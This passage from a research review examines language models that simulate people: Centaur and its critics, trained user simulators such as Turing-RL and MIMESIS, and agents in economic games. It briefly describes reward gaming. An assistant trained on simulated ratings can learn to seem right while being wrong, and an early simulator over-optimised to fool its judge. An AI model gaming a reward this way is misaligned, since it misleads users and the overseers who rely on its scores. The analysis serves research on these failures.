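where p_old and p_new are the model's probabilities before and after training, β controls how far the model moves, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). Kolluri and colleagues suggest that comparing people in this way teaches the model which traits go with which answers.

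The formula also favours common answers. In the 70/30 example, 70% of the pairs prefer "yes" and 30% prefer "no". The average loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of "yes" by (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^(1/β), which is 5.4 if β is 0.5. A model that began by saying "yes" the correct 70% of the time would end at 93%. The share of people it matches would rise from 58% to 67%, but its total variation distance from the human distribution would rise from 0 to 0.23. Kolluri and colleagues' models probably stopped well short of this point, since their distributions improved slightly.

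A researcher who needs both kinds of prediction may need only one model. A model with the right distribution can also give a best guess for each person if the researcher takes its median answer instead of drawing one at random.

### Centaur: learning from whole experimental sessions

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript records one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw, their sequence of choices and any feedback. LoRA increased the number of weights by only 0.15%, and training took about five days on a single GPU. *Nature* published the study in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

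For participants who were not in the training data, Centaur's loss was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. A loss of 0.44 is like giving the person's choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible.

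Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on tasks less like its training data. In one familiar experiment, people choose spaceships that take them to planets in search of treasure. When the researchers replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur still beat Llama, by 60% to 53% on the same measure. It also won by 66% to 54% when they added a third option to a two-option game, and by 19% to 15% on logical reasoning problems, which they had deliberately left out of the training data.

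In these tests, Centaur always saw the person's real earlier choices. In three experiments, Binz and colleagues also had it continue from its own choices, as it would in a simulation. The simulated sessions resembled human ones, including in the mix of learning strategies across people. Namazova and colleagues (2025), however, report that Centaur predicts the next choice well but fails to reproduce human behaviour when it generates whole sessions. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics also objected to its superhuman reaction times and digit recall.

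### The dispute over shortcuts

People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can often guess the next choice without understanding the experiment. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) attributes much of Centaur's advantage to these patterns.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the list of past choices. Without the instructions, or with the misleading order, Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the past choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

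The misleading instruction to always press J is the weakest part of this case. Centaur was trained to predict what the person in the transcript does next, and that person did not always press J, so predicting correctly meant ignoring the instruction. The test with only past choices is more revealing, because it shows that some of Centaur's advantage over the specialised models has nothing to do with the task. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text on every task, so it was using more than the past choices.

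Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation on a wider range of experiments. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, keeping the past choices and text layout. This eliminated 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and left them predicting worse than chance, so past choices and a familiar layout can't explain most of their performance. The below-chance score also suggests that the placeholders misled the models, so the 75.7% may overstate how much they normally rely on the missing details.

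They also changed the order of the trials in two experiments. This made a difference where earlier responses determined what came next, but not where each trial was independent of the others. We would not expect this pattern if the model had learned only a general tendency to repeat choices.

Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's criticism when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Their 2026 paper on Psych-201 does not name the critics, but it reports that Centaur predicted people better than its base model on new tasks outside its training data, by an average Cohen's d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is at least twice as large as the average harm that Binz and colleagues found from instruction tuning or reasoning training.

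This is good evidence that Centaur didn't merely memorise its training experiments. It could still rely on shortcuts, such as predicting from patterns in people's earlier choices, because people also repeat and alternate their choices in new experiments. For a simulation, the decisive test is whether changing the instructions or rewards changes the model's behaviour as it changes people's, when the model has no real choices to copy.

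### Familiar experiments and new ones

Oh and Gobet's results show that a good score on new participants can be misleading. With enough trainable weights in the correction, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, however, the larger models did much better than the smaller ones, and only three of the 14 trained models beat an untrained Qwen3-14B. A small model may therefore be enough for adding participants to a familiar experiment, but a new experiment needs a large one.

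*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that Centaur's simulated data helped researchers discover theories that also applied to people. The task was similar to one in Psych-101. It gave participants no feedback and its trials were independent, which avoided a known weakness in how Centaur handles sequences. The paper recommends using human participants when the task is further from the training data.

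### What each dataset can teach

The differences between these models partly reflect what their training data contain.

| Dataset | One training example | What a model can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubPOP | A group, a question and the share giving each answer | How opinion divides within and between groups | How one person's answers go together; reactions to treatments |
| SocSci210 | A person's demographics, a treatment, a question and one answer | How answers vary with treatments and demographics | Learning over repeated choices; answers in people's own words |
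| Psych-101 | One person's whole session | How people learn from feedback and repeat or change their choices | The same person in different experiments |

In 2025, Yutong Xie and colleagues released Be.FM, a family of models. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its training data include personality questionnaires from 17,667 people, choices by 68,790 people in six economic games, and the abstracts of 2,703 behavioural science papers. The abstracts could teach a model what researchers have learned, but HumanStudy-Bench found that information about a bias does not necessarily make an agent show that bias.

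A model can't learn from Psych-101 whether someone who takes risks in a gambling task is also generous in an economic game. This gap matters for digital twins, and it may be one reason Centaur was no better than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues used it to build them.

In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data to fill this gap. They assigned each of 591 Americans six tasks from two of four categories: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, recognising patterns, and dividing money or cooperating. Their model uses a person's choices in one task to predict that person's choices in another.

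Cross-Centaur beat Centaur in every comparison, even when the two tasks came from different categories, and the gain depended on giving it the right person's earlier choices. But the gains were small. For tasks from different categories, it gave people's choices 4% to 9% more probability than Centaur did. Its gain over an untrained Qwen3-14B was about 10% for learning from rewards but only 1% to 2% for the other three categories. Either people's habits carry over only weakly between such tasks, or 591 people are too few for the model to learn the connections.

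### Changes of population, period and format

SubPOP offers the best evidence that gains carry over to a different survey, since the improvement on the GSS was about as large as on Pew's own questions. Both surveys are American, though, and both use multiple-choice questions. SocSci210 is also entirely American, and Kolluri and colleagues did not test their models on other countries or on open-ended answers. Suh and colleagues mention other projects that trained models on the World Values Survey to predict opinion by country, but even if those models succeeded, that would not show that a model trained only on Americans can predict opinion in other countries.

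The evidence that these models generalize across time is weaker. Twelve of the 14 Pew surveys in OpinionQA took place before any of the surveys in SubPOP's training data, so the models were mostly tested on predicting past opinion, while pollsters usually need to predict future opinion. Suh and colleagues leave open whether their models can follow changes in opinion. To find out, a researcher could train a model on surveys up to a certain date and test it on later ones, using each question's last known result as the baseline. Opinion on many questions changes slowly, so that baseline may be harder to beat than any of the prompted models in these studies.

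## Training agents by reward and human judgement

Most of the fine-tuned models so far only had to choose among fixed options, but a user simulator has to write its own messages. It can imitate a real user well without repeating that user's words, so several projects from 2026 use rewards or human judgements in training. Some use the same kind of reward training that helps turn base models into assistants, but reward messages that resemble a user's.

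### How untrained user simulators differ from customers

Developers often test a customer-service assistant by having another language model play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on 18 online shopping tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The assistant, GPT-4o, succeeds only if it leaves the shop's database in exactly the right state and gives the customer all the information the task requires.

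With American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time, not far below the 50% it achieved with simulated customers. But the simulation was a poor guide to which tasks were hard. The researchers had graded the tasks by running each one five times with a simulated customer. With Americans, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times. Averaged over six levels of difficulty, the simulated and human success rates differed by 15.1 percentage points.

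Some of this gap is probably chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the tasks that looked impossible probably weren't. Chance in the grading is a weaker explanation for differences between groups of participants, because the grades were the same for everyone. The gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% versus 50.6%).

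Simulated customers used polite words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. They also seem to have made fewer mistakes. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62% of those with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

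Even stronger models still don't behave like real users. *MIMESIS* reports that a GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users, but in 82% to 84% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, probably because these models are too cooperative. Two small Qwen models without special training instead lowered the success rate by about 15 points.

### Why copying real replies may not be enough

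One remedy is to fine-tune a model on real users' messages. In principle, the usual supervised loss can teach the model how often people write each possible reply, as it does for poll answers. But a poll question has hundreds or thousands of recorded answers, while a particular conversation usually has only one recorded reply. Training makes that reply more likely but gives the model no direct information about the many others the same user could have written.

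A model rewarded for similarity to the recorded reply can also do best by always giving the typical answer, like a digital twin scored on accuracy. Suppose that at some point in a conversation 40% of users would ask a follow-up question, 35% would change the subject and 25% would complain. A reward for matching the kind of reply then favours a simulated population in which everyone asks a follow-up question.

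### Rewarding replies that pass for the user's own

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulated user's reply if a judge can't tell it from the real user's. They call the method Turing-RL, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's answers can pass for a person's.

Qwen3-8B was trained separately on two collections, one of conversations between AI assistants and people from 75 countries, and the other of Reddit discussions. For each user, the model received a few earlier conversations and a short description of the user's habits. It first learned from real replies by supervised fine-tuning. In the reward stage, it wrote four replies at a time, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four.

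The judge was a much larger Qwen model. It read the user's history, the current conversation and two replies in random order, one real and one generated. It then gave a score s from 1, if it was confident that the real reply was the human one, to 7, if it was confident that the generated one was. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

The reward is capped, so scores of 5, 6 and 7 earn the same amount. Wang and colleagues added the cap because, in early runs, the model learned to write replies that the judge found substantially more human than the real ones. A perfect simulator would average 4, a tie with the real replies, so the cap removes only part of the incentive to seem more human than they do. A further penalty discourages replies that are much longer or shorter than the real one.

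Turing-RL scored highest on both collections when a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the scoring. It beat supervised fine-tuning alone, training that rewarded similarity to the real reply, and training that rewarded giving the real reply a high probability. It also beat GPT-5, which did little better than the untrained Qwen3-8B because its replies were long and hedged.

The human test was less favourable. In it, 360 people saw a user's history and judged which of two replies the user had written. The table shows how often they chose the generated reply, with a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

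| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

If the aim is for generated replies to be indistinguishable from real ones, the ideal is 50%, which supervised training had already reached on chat. The Turing reward reached 57%, meaning that its replies looked more human than the real ones. Wang and colleagues treat a higher percentage as better, and by that standard the Turing reward did best on chat. On Reddit, it clearly improved on supervised training, but so did the similarity reward.

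The Turing reward may teach style more than content. A version given only the description of the user's habits seemed about as human to the judge as one also given earlier conversations, but its replies were less like what the user had written.

### Simulating what users think but don't write

A dissatisfied user may rephrase a request instead of complaining. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, therefore have the simulator assess the assistant privately before writing each message. The assessment contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instructions, and a reaction (critique, praise or neutral), with a few words of feedback where relevant. In one example, the simulated user rates the assistant 2 and notes that it misunderstood, but writes only "try something different".

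The simulator learns this by supervised fine-tuning on data from about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The users never recorded their thoughts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them. It labelled 14% of the reactions as critiques and only 1% as praise. The simulated user's ratings later serve as the reward for training an assistant.

The table shows results on 4,000 other conversations, for Gemini and for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. The first score is 100 if the simulator criticises the assistant exactly when the real user did. The second is the correlation with the ratings Gemini inferred. The third compares word use and other text statistics, with 1 as a perfect match.

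| Simulator | Timing of critiques | Ratings | Text statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 79.0 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, prompted | 72.4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on messages | 73.8 | none | 0.86 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned with hidden assessments | 69.9 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning made the text much more realistic, but at this size the hidden assessments did not improve it further. They also made the timing of critiques worse at all three sizes of Gemma tested, because the simulators missed more of the occasions when real users complained. The main benefit of the assessments is the ratings. Naous and colleagues found that these correlated more strongly with real users' ratings than ratings from prompted simulators of the same size did. As a reward for training assistants, the ratings worked about as well as an external judge and required less than half as much computation.

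The simulated thoughts cover only what a user could notice, such as a missing part of the answer or the wrong format. This is realistic, but it lets an assistant game the reward. A confident answer with an error the user couldn't detect can earn a high rating, so training could make an assistant better at seeming right.

### MIMESIS and difficult users

The simulator in *MIMESIS*, developed mainly at Meta, learns partly from users' reports of what they were thinking. In the first of three training stages, a Qwen3.5 model learns from 21.2 million examples to predict the user's next message. In the second, it trains on 2,155 conversations in which users explained why they had sent each message and how they felt about the replies. It learns to write a similar explanation as a private thought before each message.

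Reward training, the second stage, seems to repair damage from the first. On MISTAKES, one of the tasks in the SOUL benchmark, the original 9-billion-parameter model scored 60.7. Training on messages alone cut its reasoning from about 540 words to 56 and its score to 25.7. Reward training then raised the score only to 36.0. When training also included the users' reported thoughts, the final model reasoned at length again and scored 63.0.

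The third stage rewards the simulator on 23 SOUL tasks and on customer-service conversations, most of which require it to behave in one of 13 difficult ways. GPT-5.6 identified these behaviours in the 2,155 conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others include adding requirements after the assistant has made progress, refusing to clarify a request and belittling the assistant. A third of the training conversations require no difficult behaviour, so the simulator doesn't learn to be difficult all the time.

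For the difficult behaviours, the reward combines four scores between 0 and 1:

r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) ÷ 5

Here e measures whether the behaviour appears, p whether it comes at a suitable moment, n how natural the conversation is, and c how well it fits the facts of the case. The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of showing it. Early in training, the larger model did this in 41% of conversations, such as by announcing that it would now act as a frustrated customer. This largely stopped within 50 training steps. The weights can still reward caricature, since a well-timed outburst that was completely unnatural and contradicted the facts would earn 0.70. Naturalness improved slightly during training, though.

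The SOUL-Index, on which MIMESIS-9B narrowly beat Claude Opus 5, is a generous test, because the model had trained on SOUL tasks and GPT-5.5 served as a judge in both training and testing. Comparisons with recorded human conversations on other benchmarks are more informative:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | MIMESIS-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in an assistant's success rate on τ-bench, in points | 18.8 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
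| Match with the behaviour of real users in RealUserSim | 76.5% | 80.6% | 94.0% |
| How often a judge can identify the simulated conversation | 99% | 92% | 89% |

MIMESIS makes tasks about as hard as real users do, but its conversations are still easy to recognise as simulated. Training on difficult behaviours helped on all three benchmarks.

The researchers also used the simulator, MIMESIS, to train an assistant. Across eight sets of tasks, the assistant averaged 26.1 points when trained with GPT-5.5 as its user and 29.5 when trained with MIMESIS. The score rose to 31.1 when a coaching model turned the simulator's private thoughts and next messages into advice during training. The assistants were tested with nine users they had not trained with, but all nine were language models, so the gain might not carry over to people.

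### Judging single steps in a simulated town

In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge each step, because a judge who sees only a finished conversation or a whole simulated day can't easily tell which decision went wrong. Their system, SimPref, uses agents that, like those in Smallville, store memories, rate their importance, reflect on them, make plans, act and talk.

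The researchers designed 30 social events, each with four to eight agents who had different goals and different information. Eight software engineers controlled two or three agents per event. Whenever one of these agents had to decide something, GPT-4o proposed three options. The engineer saw only the information available to the agent, then chose an option or wrote a better one. Over four weeks, this produced 57,239 pairs of a preferred and a rejected option. About 40% of the pairs concerned the importance of memories, 34% actions and 18% dialogue.

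GPT-4o also ranked its own options. For the importance of memories, its first choice matched the engineer's 29% of the time, slightly less than the 33% expected from choosing at random. Agents retrieve memories partly by importance, so an agent that gives a change of meeting time a low score may fail to recall it and turn up at the wrong hour.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on the preferred options, then used contrastive training on the pairs. In ten new events, the models from both steps scored higher than the originals on all five measures, which included being in the right place, acting at the right time and staying in character. Most of the gain came from the first step. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 assigned the scores by rating records of three simulated days.

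But the engineers in this study judged competence, meaning whether an option was feasible, well timed and useful for the agent's goal, so the behaviour they preferred wasn't necessarily more human. Real guests forget appointments and talk to the wrong people, and this training would tend to remove such errors. To make agents more realistic, the engineers would have to choose what the person being simulated would probably do, even when it is a mistake.

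### Fitting a simulated expert without changing the model

A program can reproduce some features of behaviour by copying how often people show them. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this for planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. An AI planner has incomplete records, and a human operator knows the missing facts, for instance that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. The planner can ask questions before submitting a plan and revise it up to twice if the operator rejects it.

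The researchers recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. The participants weren't experts, so they received notes with the missing facts and a check of each plan. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary prompted model withheld the fact 7% of the time.

In CalOp, their simulated operator, a program first draws the type of reply at random, using the rates at which participants accepted, rejected, hinted or corrected. It also draws the reply's length and the maximum number of facts. A language model then selects the facts that the planner has asked about, and a second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style. The program controls how often the operator withholds information, so the model doesn't have to learn this.

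CalOp withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time. On 11 measures of how people reply, its average distance from the human data was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the prompted model. The comparison apparently includes replies that the researchers had used to set CalOp's rates, so some of the match comes from that fitting. The planner's final plan was optimal in 81.5% of sessions with people, 83.3% with the prompted model and 77.3% with CalOp, so the prompted model was closer to people on this measure. CalOp was closer on a measure that also counts how bad the non-optimal plans were.

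CalOp also draws its behaviour from the same rates in every session. If some people nearly always withhold the fact and others nearly always state it, CalOp will match the overall rate, but each of its simulated operators will withhold the fact at that rate. Earlier versions used individual profiles, but Tang and colleagues dropped them.

### When the judge has its own idea of a human

A language model used as a judge can reward only what it rates as human-like, and training can greatly magnify a slight preference in its ratings. At the theoretical optimum of training, a reward r multiplies a reply's probability by exp(r ÷ β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Wang and colleagues set β to only 0.001. Suppose their judge rates messages without capital letters 0.3 points more human on its seven-point scale. These messages get an extra reward of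 0.05, which would multiply their odds by exp(50) at the optimum. Training stops long before then, but it pushes simulated users towards lower case for as long as it runs.

A judge that reads one reply at a time also can't detect a lack of variety. In the earlier example, a simulator that always asks a natural follow-up question could pass as human every time, even though 60% of real users would do something else. The Turing reward therefore doesn't by itself prevent the narrowing that a similarity reward causes. Detecting that narrowing requires comparing many simulated replies with many real ones.

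Testing with a different judge from the one used in training helps, but judges can share biases, and they can also disagree. *MIMESIS* had three models compare its messages with those of Osim-8B, another trained simulator. Claude Opus 5 preferred MIMESIS in 61% of cases and Osim in 15%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash preferred MIMESIS in 43% and Osim in 24%. On another benchmark, frontier models scored higher than MIMESIS on similarity to users' style, but a judge could more easily identify their conversations as simulated.

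People are not necessarily better judges than language models. In the Turing-RL study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as accurate as the human participants in most comparisons. The participants preferred the generated chat replies to the real ones, perhaps because people have their own ideas of how a real user writes.

An assistant's success rate is a less subjective measure of a simulator than ratings of how human it sounds. If a simulator writes convincing messages but reveals every fact at once, the assistant will succeed too often. However, in the planning tasks, the prompted operator led to optimal final plans nearly as often as people did, even though it withheld facts far less often. Developers therefore need to compare both the outcomes and the behaviour that leads to them with records of real users.

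## Testing fairness, trust and cooperation between agents

In many simulations, agents interact, so what each one does depends on what the others do. Economists have studied such situations for decades with simple games played for money. Researchers therefore have plenty of human data for comparison, and they don't need a judge to interpret the agents' choices, because each choice is a number or one of a few options.

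### Four games and how people play them

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) collects the usual human results for the following games, mostly from reviews of many experiments.

- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. People offer about 40% on average and reject about 16% of offers.
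- **Trust game.** One player has 10 dollars and can send any part of it to another. The experimenter triples this amount, and the second player decides how much to return. People send about half and return about 37% of the tripled sum, so sending 5 dollars brings back about 5.55.
- **Public goods game.** Each of four players gets 20 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. Every point contributed pays 0.4 points to each player, so it costs the contributor 0.6 but earns the group 1.6. People start by contributing about half and are down to about 15% by the tenth round.
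- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. People cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds, and less often as the game goes on.

### Envy and guilt as numbers

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that can explain why people turn down money. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the player's utility is

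u = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

The envy weight α measures how much the player minds having less than the other player, and the guilt weight β measures how much the player minds having more.

If a responder is offered 3 dollars out of 10, accepting is worth 3 − α(7 − 3) = 3 − 4α, where α is the envy weight, and rejecting is worth 0. A responder with an envy weight of 0.5 values the offer at 1 and accepts it, while one with an envy weight of 1 values it at −1 and rejects it.

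A researcher can also infer the weights from choices. A responder who refuses 2 dollars but accepts 3 must have an envy weight between 0.33 and 0.75. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) illustrates with calculations how the prisoner's dilemma can reveal guilt. If the other player cooperates, defecting is worth 5 − 5β and cooperating is worth 3, so a player cooperates only if the guilt weight β is above 0.4. If the other player defects, cooperating brings less money and more envy, so the player defects too. The formula therefore predicts conditional cooperation, or cooperating only with those who cooperate.

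Offers in the ultimatum game are a poorer measure of guilt, because a selfish proposer may offer half for fear of rejection.

Real choices are inconsistent, so researchers usually allow for noise. In the ultimatum game, for example, the probability of acceptance can be

p(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−u ÷ λ))

where a larger λ means more random choices. An offer worth 1 has a 73% chance of acceptance if λ is 1 and a 55% chance if λ is 5. The researcher then finds the values of α, β and λ that make all the observed choices most probable.

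### Comparing people's weights with agents'

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, adding a term for moral reasoning. They gave GPT-4o the same games 112 people had played in an earlier experiment, with six sets of payoffs for each game. In their prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first and the other could respond.

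| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperates | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other defects | 6% | 2% |
| Trusts the other player with money | 44% | 97% |
| Repays trust | 33% | 95% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% |
| Envy weight | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Guilt weight | 0.24 | 0.61 |

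Overall acceptance rates were similar, but when the offer was 15 points out of 100 and rejection gave both players 10, people accepted 81% of the time and GPT-4o only 54%. The fitted envy weight of 0.035 does not explain why GPT-4o refused so often, because it would make the offer worth about 12.5 points, more than the 10 from rejecting it.

After the other player cooperated, between 15% and 50% of people did the same, depending on how much they could gain by defecting. GPT-4o cooperated at least 90% of the time for every set of payoffs, and Lu and colleagues suggest that it may be applying a fixed rule. But the formula predicts cooperation for all six sets of payoffs whenever the guilt weight is above 0.56. These games therefore can't distinguish an agent with a strong aversion to being ahead from one that always returns cooperation, though games with a larger temptation to defect could.

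OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly cooperated in the same games, so not all language models show high guilt. It does recur in older assistants. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the formula to several models' play in the ultimatum game and found more guilt and less envy than in people. This reverses Fehr and Schmidt's assumption about people, set out in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), that guilt is no larger than envy and lies between 0 and 1. At a guilt weight of 1 or more, a player who was ahead would gain nothing by keeping another dollar.

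The estimates depend heavily on the method. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, report an envy weight of 0.454 and a guilt weight of 0.542 for Gemma-7B, a small model that accepted almost any positive offer. Accepting 1 dollar out of 10 implies an envy weight of at most 0.125, but accepting 1 out of 4 allows any weight up to 0.5. The sums to be divided ranged from 2 to 10, so the estimate of 0.454 may reflect the small sums more than envy. They also give 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical human range for envy, far above the 0.16 in the table. A fair comparison requires people and agents to play the same games and researchers to estimate both sets of weights in the same way.

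Agents can also give less weight to others' outcomes than people do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) estimated how much weight each member of a pair put on the partner's outcome when making risky decisions. The average was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for Llama-3.3-70B agents with personas. Frequent mistakes could make an agent appear to have unusual preferences, so *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and decision errors separately.

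### Setting the weights

After estimating the weights for people, a researcher can try to give them to agents by describing the preferences in a prompt, but the agents may then switch abruptly from one choice to another. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) instead strengthened or weakened patterns of activity inside the model. This changed behaviour more gradually than prompting did in choices between a safe and a risky reward, and the results for the ultimatum game were similar.

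Lu and colleagues calculated the best choices for a purely selfish player and for one who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. This produces two idealized types of player. To simulate a population, the researcher would have to calculate choices from the weights people give to each consideration, and vary those weights between agents as they vary between people.

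### An early success with trust

The best-known positive result comes from Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* They had older models, including GPT-4, play the trust game and several variants using 53 personas. They concluded that GPT-4 had high "behavioral alignment" with people, in both its actions and the reasons it gave, while smaller models matched people less well.

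One test compared the trust game with a version in which the second player could not return anything. People sent 6.00 dollars on average in the trust game and 3.60 when nothing could be returned, so 2.40 dollars of what they sent depended on the chance of getting something back. GPT-4 sent 6.90 and 6.30 dollars, a difference in the same direction but only a quarter as large.

In another test, people were more willing to rely on another person than on a gamble with the same chance of success, by 54% to 29%. GPT-4 exaggerated this preference, with figures of 72% and 21%.

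Xie and colleagues also had 16 pairs of agents play the trust game repeatedly and looked for three patterns seen in human pairs. Each pattern appeared in at least 14 of the GPT-4 pairs, but in only 7 to 10 of the GPT-3.5 pairs. The patterns are fairly loose, though. One is that the second player usually returns more than the first player sent, which is easy because the experimenter triples what the first player sends.

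### SILICA and the difference between starting and continuing

Bin Tareaf built SILICA to compare groups of agents with people more strictly. It has five environments: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a set of bargaining games, the 11–20 game, and a naming game in which 24 agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a shared name. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For most averages, a model counted as matching people only if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human figure lay within a margin set in advance. The margin for contributions to the public good was 10 percentage points.

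| Usual human result | Models that matched it |
|---|---|
| Contribute about half in the first round | 8 of 11 |
| Contribute about 15% in the tenth round | 0 of 11 |
| Offer about 40% in the ultimatum game | 1 of 12 |
| Give about 28% in the dictator game | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperate in 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemma rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Settle on a shared name | 10 of 12 |

In the public goods game, seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and only one contributed less. In a much simpler program, where players base their contributions on what others have given, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as they do among people.

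Even the first-round match is weak evidence, because half is an obvious round number and Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in every run. The test also compares only average contributions, not their spread.

All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so frontier models might do better. But their failure to develop as people do fits the finding that post-trained models predict human play worse than base models once a game has a history of earlier moves.

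### Punishment and conditional cooperation

People contribute more to a public good when they can pay to punish those who contribute little. In SILICA, Bin Tareaf could test this for nine models, and the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of them, by as much as 53 percentage points. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, so agents evidently use punishment but don't respond to it as people do.

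Agents also punish too readily when they are only observers. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), people and four models watched someone divide 30 points with another player. Observers could wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up some of their own 10 points, and the required amount varied from 0 to 9. People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as they had to give up more points. The models punished much more often as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and their punishment rate then stayed high. Having to give up more points generally deterred them less than it deterred people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more often when it had to give up more.

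Participants reported their emotions before deciding, and a second experiment showed that this made both people and agents punish more. The increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. A researcher who adds such a question to make agents more human-like may therefore make them harsher.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are closer to people than other models are, but their results are mixed. The reasoning model o3-mini was the most similar to people in how emotions and choices went together (a correlation of 0.75), but DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, was no closer (0.62) than DeepSeek-V3, which is not one (0.63). DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing were also about 45 times the human odds.

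A simulated group can cooperate at human-like rates even when its agents don't individually behave like people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Cooperation among Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. The researchers had chosen Llama 4 from nine models because its average cooperation came closest to the human data, so some of this agreement comes from the selection.

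On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, individual agents' cooperation rates varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.17 for people. On a second network, where the number of neighbours varied, the agents' spread was nearly right (0.15, compared with 0.16 for people).

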